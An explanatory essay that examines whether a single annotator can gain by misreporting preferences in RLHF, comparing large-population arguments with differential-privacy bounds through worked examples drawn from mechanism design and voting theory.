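# Can an individual annotator profit from lying? Large-population and differential-privacy arguments for honest feedback in AI training

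## What could an annotator gain by lying, and why might the gain vanish?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. For example, a chatbot's developer shows people two answers to the same question, asks which they prefer, and trains the chatbot towards the kind of answer they chose. An annotator (some papers say "labeler" or "rater") is a person whose ratings or comparisons are used in this training.

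Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them read too fast, but often because they want different things from the model. One likes blunt answers and another likes careful ones, or they differ over politics. An annotator might therefore misstate her preferences to move the model towards what she wants. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raise the possibility that annotators do this to reinforce narratives they favour. Their case is hypothetical, and the paper is theoretical, with no data on real annotators.

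One reply to the worry is that a single annotator has too little influence to make lying worthwhile. This argument has two versions, one based on the large number of annotators and the other on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard pipeline in two stages. In the first, the developer fits a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score r. The fit usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which an annotator picks response y over response y′ with probability

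1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

Two responses with equal scores each win half of the time, and a response that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time. Fitting finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. It normally pools everyone's choices, so each response gets one score however much the annotators disagree.

In the second stage, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If this optimisation went perfectly, the new probability of each response would be proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one comes out about 52% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99% of the time with β = 50. Halpern and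 colleagues warn that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow in this way. Small distortions that an annotator introduces by lying can grow in the same way.

The first stage also amounts to a vote. If comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give any score to any response, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks the responses exactly as the Borda count does. The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by how often each beats a randomly drawn rival, and people have long known how to manipulate it by voting dishonestly.

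An annotator can gain from lying only if she cares about something the lie can change. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each annotator has her own reward function, and that her utility is the average reward that function assigns to what the final model does. She cares about the reward model's scores only because they affect the final model's behaviour, and her utility doesn't include her pay.

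### A lie that works

The appendix of the same paper gives a small example. The model can behave in one of two ways, a or b, and each behaviour has two features, which we can call brevity and caution. Behaviour a has feature values (1/2, 1/2) and b has (3/4, 0). Each annotator puts a weight on each feature and values a behaviour at the weighted sum. The first annotator's true weights are (1, 0), so she cares only about brevity. The second annotator's are (0, 1). The training rule adds up the reported values and picks the behaviour with the higher total.

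| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, honest report | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second annotator, honest report | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| First annotator, reporting (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after her false report | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both annotators report honestly, a wins and the first annotator gets 1/2. If she instead reports the weights (1, −1), as though she disliked caution, b wins and she gets 3/4, a gain of 1/4. The second annotator drops from 1/2 to 0, and the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

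The first annotator reports (1, −1) because the −1 cancels the other annotator's report. Honest reports sum to (1, 1). With the lie, the sum is (1, 0), which matches her own preferences, so the rule would pick her favourite from any set of behaviours. But she has to know the other annotator's weights to choose the right lie. Suppose the second annotator cared only mildly about caution, with weights (0, 1/5). The same lie then makes the sum (1, −4/5), and the trained model avoids caution, even though the first annotator is indifferent to it. Given a choice between behaviours with features (1, 1) and (1/2, 0), the model picks the second, which is worth 1/2 to her, whereas honest reports would have led it to pick the first, which is worth 1.

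In practice, annotators are asked for choices, not weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest first annotator, who values b by 1/4 more than a, picks b in about 56% of repeated comparisons. To imitate someone with the weights (1, −1), she would pick it in about 68%. If both annotators make equally many comparisons and the developer pools them, this lie raises the overall share for b from 47% to 53%, so a pooled reward model also changes its ranking. The original example assumes enough comparisons for perfect estimates and leaves out the penalty for drift, which is why the top-ranked option gets all the probability. With a low β, the same lie would only make b somewhat more frequent.

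### Lies, slips and pay

For both arguments, a misreport is a report that differs from the annotator's true preference and that she makes to change the trained model in her favour. One odd label is no evidence of misreporting, since an honest annotator in the example picks a over b 44% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore model the lie as a false set of weights that the annotator uses to answer every question. They avoid defining it as flipping individual labels, which would confuse manipulation with correcting accidental errors.

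Plenty of bad feedback falls outside this definition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive annotators alongside strategic and ideologically motivated ones, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) says a dishonest worker might want more influence or more pay. A worker who clicks at random to finish sooner isn't trying to influence the model, so she doesn't care how little one report can change it.

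Her case calls for other remedies. *Users as Annotators* (2025), for example, proposes showing people responses from two models, one known to be better than the other, and using their choices to filter out or down-weight unreliable feedback. That test can detect poor judgement, but a skilled annotator with an agenda could pass it. Payment schemes, such as the one in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), are meant to prevent lies told for personal gain, but they rely on money, which neither the large-population argument nor the privacy argument uses.

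### How strict a guarantee to ask for

A training rule is strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report:

utility from the truth ≥ utility from any misreport.

The utilities are expected values because both the labels and the training may involve chance. The condition is strict because it must hold "whatever the others report", even if the annotator has seen everyone else's answers or everyone else is lying too.

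A rule is approximately strategyproof if no one can gain more than a small stated amount g:

utility from the truth ≥ utility from any misreport − g.

Much of the literature writes ε for this amount, but ε is also the standard symbol for the privacy parameter, a different quantity. Interpreting g requires a utility scale. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2018) scales each person's utility from 0 to 1, so g = 0.01 would mean a hundredth of the difference between her worst and best possible outcomes. The adding-up rule in the example fails the condition for every g below 1/4. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) defines regret as the most a participant could gain by misreporting in a given situation. In those terms, g is a ceiling on regret across all situations.

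The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, limits when g = 0 is possible. It applies to rules that take a ranking from each voter and return one winner. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or there is some situation in which a voter does better by submitting a false ranking. For example, suppose three annotators rank the responses w, x, y and z under the Borda count, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places. Two of them rank y, x, z, w and the third ranks w, x, y, z, so y beats x by 7 points to 6. If the third annotator instead submits x, w, z, y, then x beats y by 7 to 6, which she prefers. An and Du point out that the theorem also applies to rules a neural network has learned from data. But the theorem shows only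 that a profitable lie exists, not how large the profit is, so designers can accept some opportunities for lying and try to keep the gain from each one small.

The theorem doesn't cover the two-option example because it needs three possible winners, but the first annotator still gains by lying. She can do so because she reports how strongly she prefers b, not just that she prefers it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, block this kind of exaggeration by counting only the direction of each person's preference on each question that the deployed model will face. They prove that this question-by-question voting is strategyproof, assuming that a person's overall welfare is an average over those questions, whereas the theorem lets people rank the outcomes in any way. They prove the same of random dictatorship,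 which picks one participant at random and follows only her report.

Both rules discard information. In the example, question-by-question voting produces a tie between a and b, although the second annotator has twice as much at stake (1/2 against 1/4). Random dictatorship picks a or b with equal chance, for an expected total of 7/8, while the honest total for a is 1. Pai and Roth call the range of exactly truthful rules that use no money "extremely limited", and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that exact strategyproofness in RLHF can greatly reduce the total benefit to annotators. Rules that only keep g small are therefore more promising.

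### The two arguments

Both arguments try to show that g is small. They use the word influence for how much the distribution over outcomes changes when one annotator's report changes and all the others stay fixed. The large-population argument goes like this:

1. An annotator gains from a misreport only through its effect on the trained model.
2. Training combines her report with those of many other annotators.
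3. As the number of annotators grows, the influence of any one report shrinks towards zero.
4. Her utility has a floor and a ceiling, so a tiny change in the distribution over outcomes can bring only a tiny change in her expected utility.
5. Therefore g shrinks towards zero as the number of annotators grows.

The privacy argument keeps the first and fourth premises and replaces the middle:

1. An annotator gains from a misreport only through its effect on the trained model.
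2. The developer trains with a randomized procedure that is differentially private, meaning that a change in one person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε.
3. Her utility has a floor and a ceiling.
4. Therefore g is at most a small amount set by ε (roughly ε itself, when ε is small and utility runs from 0 to 1), however many annotators there are.

The large-population argument depends most on its third premise, which does not follow from the second. One report in a thousand moves an average by about a thousandth, but a rule that picks a single winner can switch from one behaviour to another when the average changes very slightly, and a high β brings ordinary training close to such a rule. How often the averages are close enough for one report to change the winner depends on the other annotators' opinions.

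The privacy argument doesn't depend on that kind of luck, because the developer builds in a cap on how much any one annotator can shift the outcome. The cap holds for two annotators as well as for two million, but if there are only two and neither can shift the outcome more than slightly, the trained model hardly reflects anyone's preferences. When many people's reports point the same way, their small effects add up, so the developer can use a small ε and still train a useful model. In practice, then, the privacy argument also depends on having many annotators.

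### Small gains, best reports and honest people

A small g means that a lie gains little, not that the truth is the best report or that people will be honest. With g = 0.001, some lie may still beat the truth by 0.001, and an annotator who cares only about the model and sees no downside to lying would tell it. For the truth to be the best report, the rule must be strategyproof, or something else must outweigh the gain, such as the effort of working out a good lie or the risk of misjudging the other annotators, as with the weights (0, 1/5).

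Pai and Roth see a drawback in relying on differential privacy, because it makes every report, including the truthful one, nearly as good as any other. An annotator whose report has so little influence gains little from lying, but she also has little reason to answer honestly rather than at random.

g alone does not determine whether people will be honest. Someone may lie under a strategyproof rule because she has misunderstood it. The first annotator in the example could gain a quarter of a point by lying, but she may still report (1, 0) because she doesn't know what the second annotator wants or because she thinks she agreed to answer honestly.

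## Does a large number of annotators by itself remove the gain from lying?

Economists studied this problem in markets long before language models were trained on human feedback. The standard theory of competition assumes that people take prices as given, although a seller can push the price up by holding back part of her stock. For example, suppose two farmers each bring 10 bushels of wheat to a market where buyers will spend 20 coins in total. If both sell everything, a bushel costs 1 coin and each farmer earns 10 coins. If one farmer sells only 5 bushels, the price rises to 1.33 coins and she earns 6.67 coins. She values each bushel she keeps at 0.9 coins, so her total is worth 11.17 coins, and she gains by holding back. With a hundred such farmers and 1,000 coins, holding back 5 bushels raises the price by only half a percent and leaves her with a total worth 9.53 coins, so she does better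 to sell everything.

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) proved in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* that, although acting as a price-taker is usually not a person's best response to the rest of the market, what she can gain by acting otherwise goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, if one of two conditions holds. Either the economy grows by adding copies of the same mix of people, or it approaches an economy in which equilibrium prices vary continuously, so that a tiny change in the participants can't make prices jump. A similar result may not hold for annotators, because a training rule that picks a single winner jumps at a tie.

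Between 1979 and 1992, Hammond, Champsaur and Laroque, and Jackson proved further versions of the idea for competitive exchange, according to *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives*. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) lists similar work on auctions, all of it based on the idea that people without influence might as well be truthful.

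### How many people can be influential at once?

In the 1990s, economists began to study individual influence in general, without tying it to prices. *When Are Agents Negligible?* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1995) starts from the paradox that a model with a very large but finite number of people can behave quite differently from one with a continuum of people, in which each person has exactly zero weight.

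Levine and Pesendorfer use corporate takeovers as one example. Imagine that a bidder needs 501 of 1,000 shareholders to sell, and exactly 501 plan to. Each of the 501 knows that the bid fails without her, so none of them is negligible. The same is true with more shareholders if the number planning to sell is still exactly the number needed. Now suppose every shareholder has a 5% chance of doing the opposite of what she planned. The chance that a given seller is decisive falls from 100% to about 6%, or to about 0.6% with 100,000 shareholders. Levine and Pesendorfer show that the paradox disappears in this way when others observe people's actions with some noise and the total noise doesn't shrink too fast as the group grows.

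Developers can often tell which annotator gave which label, so it matters whether the result needs anonymity. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* extends the result to small players whom one large player observes individually. The extension still requires noise, and it requires the number of actions the large player controls to stay bounded as the group grows. A developer who trains one model for everybody fits this last condition better than one who tailors a model to each annotator.

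Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, put limits on influence under any rule. They measure a player's influence by how much her action can change the probability of a collective outcome, and call her pivotal if the change exceeds a chosen threshold. They prove that influence is greatest when the players' signals have identical distributions and a simple majority decides. From this they derive a ceiling on average influence, and a ceiling on the number of pivotal players that doesn't depend on the size of the group. For example, if everyone's report is an independent coin flip, at most 63 people can each change the probability of an outcome by more than 0.1 under any rule, whether the group has a hundred members or a million.

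These ceilings apply to influence averaged over what the other players might report, so they don't rule out a large effect for one annotator in a particular situation.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Since majority rule is the extreme case, it is worth working out. Let n other annotators vote on two responses, with n even, and let each of them be equally likely to choose either one. One more annotator decides the result only if the others tie. Of the 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of votes, the fraction that are ties is close to

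√(2/(πn)).

The probability of casting the deciding vote is about 0.08 with 100 other voters and 0.008 with 10,000, so it falls only tenfold when the number of other voters grows a hundredfold.

The chance of a tie falls much faster if opinion leans one way. If each voter picks the first response with probability p, the figure for p = 0.5 is multiplied by (4p(1 − p))^(n/2). With p = 0.52 and n = 10,000 other voters, this factor is 0.9984^5,000, or about 0.00033, and the chance of a tie is about 3 in a million.

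| Other voters | Even split | 52–48 split | Split unknown, anywhere from 45–55 to 55–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0000027 | 0.0010 |

The last column shows how much the 3 in a million depends on the annotator being certain that each of the others leans 52–48. If she thinks the true split could be anywhere from 45–55 to 55–45, an even split is possible, and her chance of deciding the vote is about 1 in 1,000. That chance still shrinks as the number of voters n grows, but only about as fast as 1/n.

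An annotator's expected gain from lying is at most the chance that her report changes the result multiplied by the difference in value between her best and worst outcomes. With 10,000 other voters, each equally likely to choose either response, that limit is about 0.008 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. She actually gains nothing by lying in this vote, because voting against the response she prefers can only hurt her. Lying becomes useful when a rule counts how strongly people feel, as the adding-up rule does, or when there are more than two options.

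### One lie among a thousand

In the two-annotator example, one annotator cares only about brevity and the other only about caution. The brevity annotator lies by reporting the weights (1, −1), which lowers her reported value for a from 1/2 to 0 and leaves her reported value for b at 3/4. We now hire more annotators of each type and let one brevity annotator lie.

| Brevity annotators | Caution annotators | Honest total for a | Honest total for b | Total for a after one lie | Winner after the lie |
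|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | b |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 375 | 499.5 | a |
| 667 | 334 | 500.5 | 500.25 | 500 | b |
| 666,667 | 333,334 | 500,000.5 | 500,000.25 | 500,000 | b |

With 500 annotators of each type, a leads by 125 points and one lie reduces that lead by half a point. It would take 251 such lies to make b win, so a single liar gains nothing. With 667 of one type and 334 of the other, a leads by a quarter of a point. A single lie then makes b win and the liar gains 1/4, exactly as much as with two annotators, and the same happens with a million.

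So the smallest g that covers every situation is still 1/4. A near-tie of this kind occurs whenever there are m caution annotators and 2m − 1 brevity annotators, and the original pair is the case m = 1.

Postlewaite and Roberts's two conditions for markets help to explain the difference. Going from one annotator of each type to 500 of each replicates the original group, which makes a's lead grow with the group. The population of 667 and 334 is instead close to a two-to-one ratio, at which a and b have equal totals and the winner changes abruptly.

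Near-ties are rare, though. There are 1,002 ways to divide 1,001 annotators into the two types, and 667 to 334 is the only one in which a single lie by either type benefits the liar. An annotator who can't see the others' reports has to estimate the chance of that division. If each of the other 1,000 is a brevity annotator with probability 2/3, which is about the probability that most favors lying, the chance that exactly 666 of them are is 1 in 37, and the expected gain from the lie is about 0.007. With a million others and the same probability, the expected gain is about 0.0002. If the two types are equally common, the chance that exactly 666 of 1,000 others are brevity annotators is about 1 in 10²⁶.

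So adding annotators removes the gain from lying on average, but not in the worst case. Which of these matters depends on what an annotator can learn before she reports.

Both calculations also assume a limit on how much one report can weigh. Here the weights run from −1 to 1, so the report that most helps b against a is (1, −1). If annotators could enter any number, one person could report (1, −1000) and make b win even when the other reports come from 500 caution annotators and 499 honest brevity annotators.

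### Small effects on a score, large effects on the result

Nissim and colleagues consider the general problem of a planner who wants to choose the option with the highest score, where each option's score depends on everyone's preferences. They call the score d-sensitive if changing one person's preferences changes the score of any given option by at most d/n, where n is the number of people. For example, an average of utilities that run from 0 to 1 is 1-sensitive. In the near-tie above, the lie lowers the average for a by about 0.0005, which is within such a limit.

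But the definition compares scores only for a fixed option. Nissim and colleagues point out that the best option can still change radically, and so can the utility of the person who reported. This is the gap between the second and third premises of the large-population argument.

They also give an example of a score that isn't d-sensitive for any d. In simplified form, option A scores 1 and B scores 0 if an even number of people have a utility above some threshold, and the scores swap if the number is odd. Moving one report across the threshold always reverses the winner, however many people there are. Yet someone who knows nothing about the others, and thinks even and odd equally likely, can't use this power to make A more probable, because she doesn't know which option her change would favor. Her influence is zero by Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's measure, but the maximum possible by a worst-case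 measure. Nissim and colleagues describe differential privacy as the worst-case counterpart of the economists' measure.

Pai and Roth give another example in which a large group fails to protect against lying. Everyone in a group must go either to the beach or to the mountains, and each person is privately a beach type or a mountain type. If p is the fraction of the other people who go to the beach, the payoffs are:

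| | Goes to the beach | Goes to the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Beach type | 10p | 5(1 − p) |
| Mountain type | 5p | 10(1 − p) |

People of both types like company, and each person most wants it in her favourite place. If everyone else goes to one place, nobody wants to go to the other alone, so sending the whole group to either place is stable. Each person also has little effect on the others' payoffs. In a group of 1,001, one person changing her destination changes anyone else's payoff by at most 0.01.

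An organiser now asks people for their types. The organiser sends everyone to the beach if fewer than half say they are beach types, and to the mountains if fewer than half say they are mountain types. With 501 mountain types and 500 beach types, honest reports send everyone to the beach, where a mountain type gets 5. If one mountain type claims to be a beach type, beach types become the reported majority, everyone goes to the mountains, and she gets 10.

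The rule is odd because it sends everyone to the place that the minority prefers. If the organiser followed the majority instead, one report could still move all 1,001 people, but nobody would gain from lying. One bad rule is enough to prove Pai and Roth's point that small effects between people don't guarantee approximately honest reporting, but it is weaker evidence about rules that a sensible developer might choose. The adding-up rule is harder to dismiss, since it always picks the behaviour with the highest reported total and still rewards a lie in a near-tie.

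### Strategyproofness in the large

In *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, Azevedo and Budish (2019) propose a weaker standard than strategyproofness for rules with many participants. Honesty only has to be approximately optimal, and only for a participant who doesn't know exactly what the others will report. They argue that this standard is a useful second-best when exact strategyproofness isn't achievable.

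More precisely, she believes that the others' reports are independent draws from a probability distribution that gives every possible report a positive chance. She may know this distribution perfectly, but not the draws. A rule is strategyproof in the large if, for every such distribution and every g above zero, there is a number of participants beyond which no misreport raises anyone's expected utility by more than g. That number can depend on the distribution and on g.

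Azevedo and Budish explain the idea through prices. In a large market, a participant can treat the prices as fixed, whatever she reports, and a good rule should make honesty optimal for her given those prices. The "prices" can also be other summary statistics, such as how hard it is to get a place at each school in a matching scheme.

An auction of identical bonds in which every winner pays the same price passes the test. A bidder who wants two bonds may have a reason to understate the value of the second, because a lower bid might reduce the price she pays for the first. But this works only if her bid sets the price, which becomes unlikely as the number of bidders grows, so the expected gain goes to zero.

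If winners instead pay whatever they bid, a bidder can profit by bidding less than her true value. Suppose a bond is worth 100 to her and bids above 60 win. She gains nothing by bidding 100 but makes 39 by bidding 61. A million other bidders wouldn't change this, because a lower bid reduces her own payment even if it doesn't move the market.

The adding-up rule for annotators is strategyproof in the large. For any fixed distribution of reports, the chance that the totals for a and b fall within half a point of each other goes to zero as the group grows, and a liar can gain at most 1/4 when the totals are that close. However, the worst-case gain never falls below 1/4, no matter how large the group is.

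But it passes for a less impressive reason than the bond auction does. A bidder who can't affect the price still has a reason to bid honestly, because her bid determines whether she gets a bond. Annotators share a single trained model, so an annotator who can't affect it gets the same result whatever she reports.

### Could an annotator find a near-tie?

Someone who defends the large-population argument can accept everything above and reply that the liar needs information she won't have. With 1,001 annotators, the lie pays only if exactly 666 of the other 1,000 are brevity annotators and the rest are caution annotators. Even good knowledge of the group leaves her with a small expected gain:

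| What she knows about the other 1,000 | Chance that the lie changes the winner | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 666 are brevity annotators | 1 | 0.25 |
| Between 656 and 676 are, each number equally likely | 1 in 21 | 0.012 |
| Each one is, with probability 2/3 | 1 in 37 | 0.007 |
| Nothing: every number from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely | 1 in 1,001 | 0.0002 |

The information also becomes harder to use as the group grows. An estimate accurate to within one percentage point leaves 21 possible numbers when there are 1,000 others, but about 20,000 when there are a million. If those numbers are equally likely, the expected gain drops from 0.012 to about 0.00001.

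To profit from lying, an annotator must know which behaviours are nearly tied, not just that a near-tie exists. If they are the earlier pair with features (1, 1) and (1/2, 0), a brevity annotator can lose 1/2 by telling the same lie, twice what she could gain from it in the choice between a and b. An annotator who can't tell the two situations apart may therefore do better by being honest.

An annotator has more chances to find a near-tie when the model faces thousands of questions, but if she cares about the model's average performance over them, each question contributes only a small part of her utility. With a thousand equally important questions and a 1 in 37 chance of changing each answer, she expects to change about 27 answers. Each is worth a thousandth of what the answer was worth when there was only one question, so her expected gain is the same as in that case.

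The reply from ignorance is strong when an annotator sees only her own batch of prompts, which is probably most cases. It is weaker when the developer reveals information about the totals. If a project publishes running scores during voting, a late voter can see which comparisons are close. Recruiting by quota could have a similar effect. If a developer hires exactly 500 supporters of each of two parties, and their answers follow party lines, the total no longer comes from independent draws, and anyone who knows the quota can work out how close the vote will be.

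The number of annotators on the payroll may also be larger than the number who matter for a particular question. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* examines a market in which only a few producers hold private information. If prices reveal all of this information, the producers have a reason to misreport it, because each one has a large "informational size". Replicating the economy reduces that size. By the same reasoning, if only three of 10,000 annotators can judge answers in Icelandic, the relevant number for those answers is closer to three.

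To avoid depending on annotators' ignorance, a developer can make the choice of winner partly random, so that one report no longer decides a near-tie. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, prove that a randomized, approximately strategyproof rule can approximate any deterministic voting rule.

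## How does differential privacy cap the gain from a lie?

Randomness removes the liar's advantage at a near-tie only if there is enough of it, and differential privacy is a way to measure how much is enough. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the definition in 2006 to let people publish facts about a group without revealing much about any one member. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that if an observer can't reliably tell whether a calculation used a particular person's data, the result reveals little about her. This requires that her data hardly affect the result, so she has little to gain by falsifying them.

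### The definition

Let M be a randomized procedure that takes a list of reports, one from each person, and produces an outcome. Let D and D′ be two lists that differ in only one person's report. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of lists and every set S of outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When one person changes her report, the probability of any outcome or group of outcomes can rise by at most a factor of e^ε. Either list can be D, so the probability can also fall by at most that factor. For small ε, e^ε is about 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.105, so one changed report can move a 40% chance no lower than 36.2% and no higher than 44.2%.

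For annotators, M is the whole training run and the outcome is the trained model. S could be the set of all models that rank b above a. An annotator's report is everything she tells the developer.

The definition applies to the procedure, so nobody can check it by looking at one finished model. It also requires randomness in any rule that doesn't ignore the reports. The adding-up rule is deterministic, and in the near-tie of 667 brevity annotators and 334 caution annotators, one lie raises the chance of b from 0 to 1. Multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0, so the rule isn't private for any ε.

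### From a limit on influence to a limit on gain

McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), pointed out that this limit on influence also limits the incentive to lie. To prove this, suppose an annotator's utility u runs from 0 to 1, and fix what everyone else reports. Let T be her expected utility if she tells the truth and L her expected utility if she tells a particular lie.

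1. L is the sum, over all outcomes o, of u(o) times the probability of o after the lie.
2. Each of those probabilities is at most e^ε times the probability of o after the truth. Since u(o) is never negative, L ≤ e^ε · T.
3. Subtracting T from both sides gives L − T ≤ (e^ε − 1) · T.
4. T is at most 1, so L − T ≤ e^ε − 1.

The gain from any lie is therefore at most e^ε − 1, which is how Avigad (2008) states the theorem in seminar slides that share the paper's title. When ε is at most 1, e^ε is at most 1 + 2ε, so the gain is at most 2ε. Pai and Roth give the result in this form. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, gets a bound of ε by working from the other side:

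T ≥ e^(−ε) · L ≥ (1 − ε) · L ≥ L − ε.

The last step holds because L is at most 1.

The second step of the proof needs utilities that are never negative, and Roth warns that the inequality L ≤ e^ε · T can fail without this. Suppose an annotator values one outcome at 1 and another at −1, and honest reports make them equally likely. Then T and e^ε · T are both 0, but a lie could still raise her expected utility slightly above 0. L − T still has a limit, but a looser one. Nissim and Xiao show in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* that the limit is 2(e^ε − 1) when utilities run from −1 to 1, which is twice the limit for utilities from 0 to 1.

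The converse also holds. Suppose L ≤ e^ε · T for every non-negative utility function. For any set of outcomes S, one such function assigns 1 to outcomes in S and 0 to all others. Expected utility is then the probability of S, so the inequality is the definition of ε-differential privacy applied to S. A procedure is therefore ε-differentially private exactly when no single change of report can multiply anyone's expected utility by more than e^ε, for any non-negative utility function.

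### A tighter cap

The bound e^ε − 1 is looser than it needs to be, because the proof uses the definition of differential privacy in only one direction. If a lie makes some outcomes more likely, it must make others less likely, and the definition limits those decreases too.

The liar gains most if she values at 1 every outcome that the lie makes more likely, and at 0 every other outcome. Let p be the total probability of her favoured outcomes after the truth, and q their probability after the lie. Her gain is q − p, and privacy imposes two conditions:

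- q ≤ e^ε · p
- 1 − p ≤ e^ε · (1 − q)

The gap between q and p is widest when both conditions hold with equality. Solving them gives p = 1/(e^ε + 1) and q = e^ε/(e^ε + 1), so the cap is

g = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The cap, g = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), is about ε/2 for small ε. No smaller cap holds for all ε-differentially private procedures, because the following one reaches g. A developer asks a single annotator whether she prefers a or b, follows her answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and otherwise picks the other option. Switching her answer changes the chance of b by exactly g.

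| ε | e^ε | Looser bound, e^ε − 1 | Tighter bound, g | Largest possible change in the chance of the liar's favourite outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 | from 49.75% to 50.25% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.105 | 0.05 | from 47.5% to 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.72 | 0.46 | from 27% to 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 6.39 | 0.76 | from 12% to 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 2,980 | 0.999 | from 0.03% to 99.97% |

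On a scale from 0 to 1, nobody can gain more than 1, so the looser bound is useless once ε exceeds 0.69. The tighter bound always stays below 1, but at ε = 8 it still allows a single annotator to raise the probability of her favourite outcome from almost 0 to almost 1.

A large ε means only that the guarantee doesn't rule out an annotator having this much power, and a particular procedure may leave her with less. One common method, the Laplace mechanism, adds random noise to a number such as a count of votes. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) calculates that under this method one person can change the probability of any set of outcomes by at most 1 − e^(−ε/2). At ε = 1 that is 0.39, compared with the general cap of 0.46.

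Many procedures meet only a weaker standard, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

An outcome that was impossible can now become possible, with a probability of up to δ. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) derives a limit on the change in probability under this standard, which gives a cap of

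g = (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

*On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning* (2023) derives the same limit by treating p and q as the unknowns in a small optimisation problem. The allowance δ makes almost no difference when it is much smaller than ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the cap rises by about 0.000005. But with ε and δ both equal to 0.01, the cap rises from 0.005 to 0.015.

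### The exponential mechanism

Picking a model at random caps each annotator's influence and satisfies the definition with ε = 0, but the chosen model may be a poor one. McSherry and Talwar therefore also proposed the exponential mechanism, a private rule that usually makes a good choice.

The developer first gives each option a score based on the reports, such as its total reported value. Let Δ be the most that one person can change the score of any option by changing her report. The mechanism then picks option o with a probability proportional to

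e^(ε · score(o) / (2Δ)).

A higher score makes an option more likely, but never certain. When one person changes her report, no score moves by more than Δ, so each of these weights changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). An option's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. That sum also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

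Avigad gives a more general version in which each option starts with its own base weight. This has the same form as the formula for a perfectly optimised language model, with β, the strength of the developer's push, in place of ε/(2Δ). The resemblance doesn't make ordinary RLHF private, because the usual way of fitting a reward model doesn't limit how far one annotator can move a score. People also sample from the finished model many times, whereas the mechanism's guarantee covers a single draw.

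It's also easy to work out how good the mechanism's choices are. An option whose score is s points below the best has e^(−εs/(2Δ)) times the weight of the best one. With N options, the chance of picking one that falls short by s points or more is therefore at most

N · e^(−εs/(2Δ)).

With two options, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the chance of losing 106 points or more is at most 1%. With a million options, the 1% threshold rises to 368 points, so the bound grows fairly slowly as options are added. The formula doesn't depend on the number of annotators. A loss of 106 points is about a tenth of a point per annotator when there are 1,000 annotators, and about a ten-thousandth of a point when there are a million.

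### The near-tie with noise

The mechanism requires a finite Δ, so the developer has to limit how much one report can change a total. Suppose the developer counts any reported value below 0 as 0 and any above 1 as 1. None of the reported values in the example change, and one person can now change a total by at most 1, so Δ = 1.

With 667 brevity annotators and 334 caution annotators, the honest totals are 500.5 for a and 500.25 for b. At ε = 0.1, the chance of b is

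1 / (1 + e^(0.1 × 0.25 / 2)) = 0.497.

If one brevity annotator lies, the total for a falls to 500, so b leads by a quarter of a point and its chance of being chosen rises to 0.503. The liar's value for b exceeds her value for a by 1/4, so her expected gain is about 0.0016. Under the adding-up rule, the same lie gained her 0.25, about 160 times as much.

Her gain is also well below the cap. She has only 1/4 at stake, so her cap is a quarter of 0.05, or 0.0125. Her gain is smaller than that because her lie shifts the gap between the two totals by only half a point, while the mechanism allows for two, and because with only two options the mechanism protects privacy more strongly than the definition requires.

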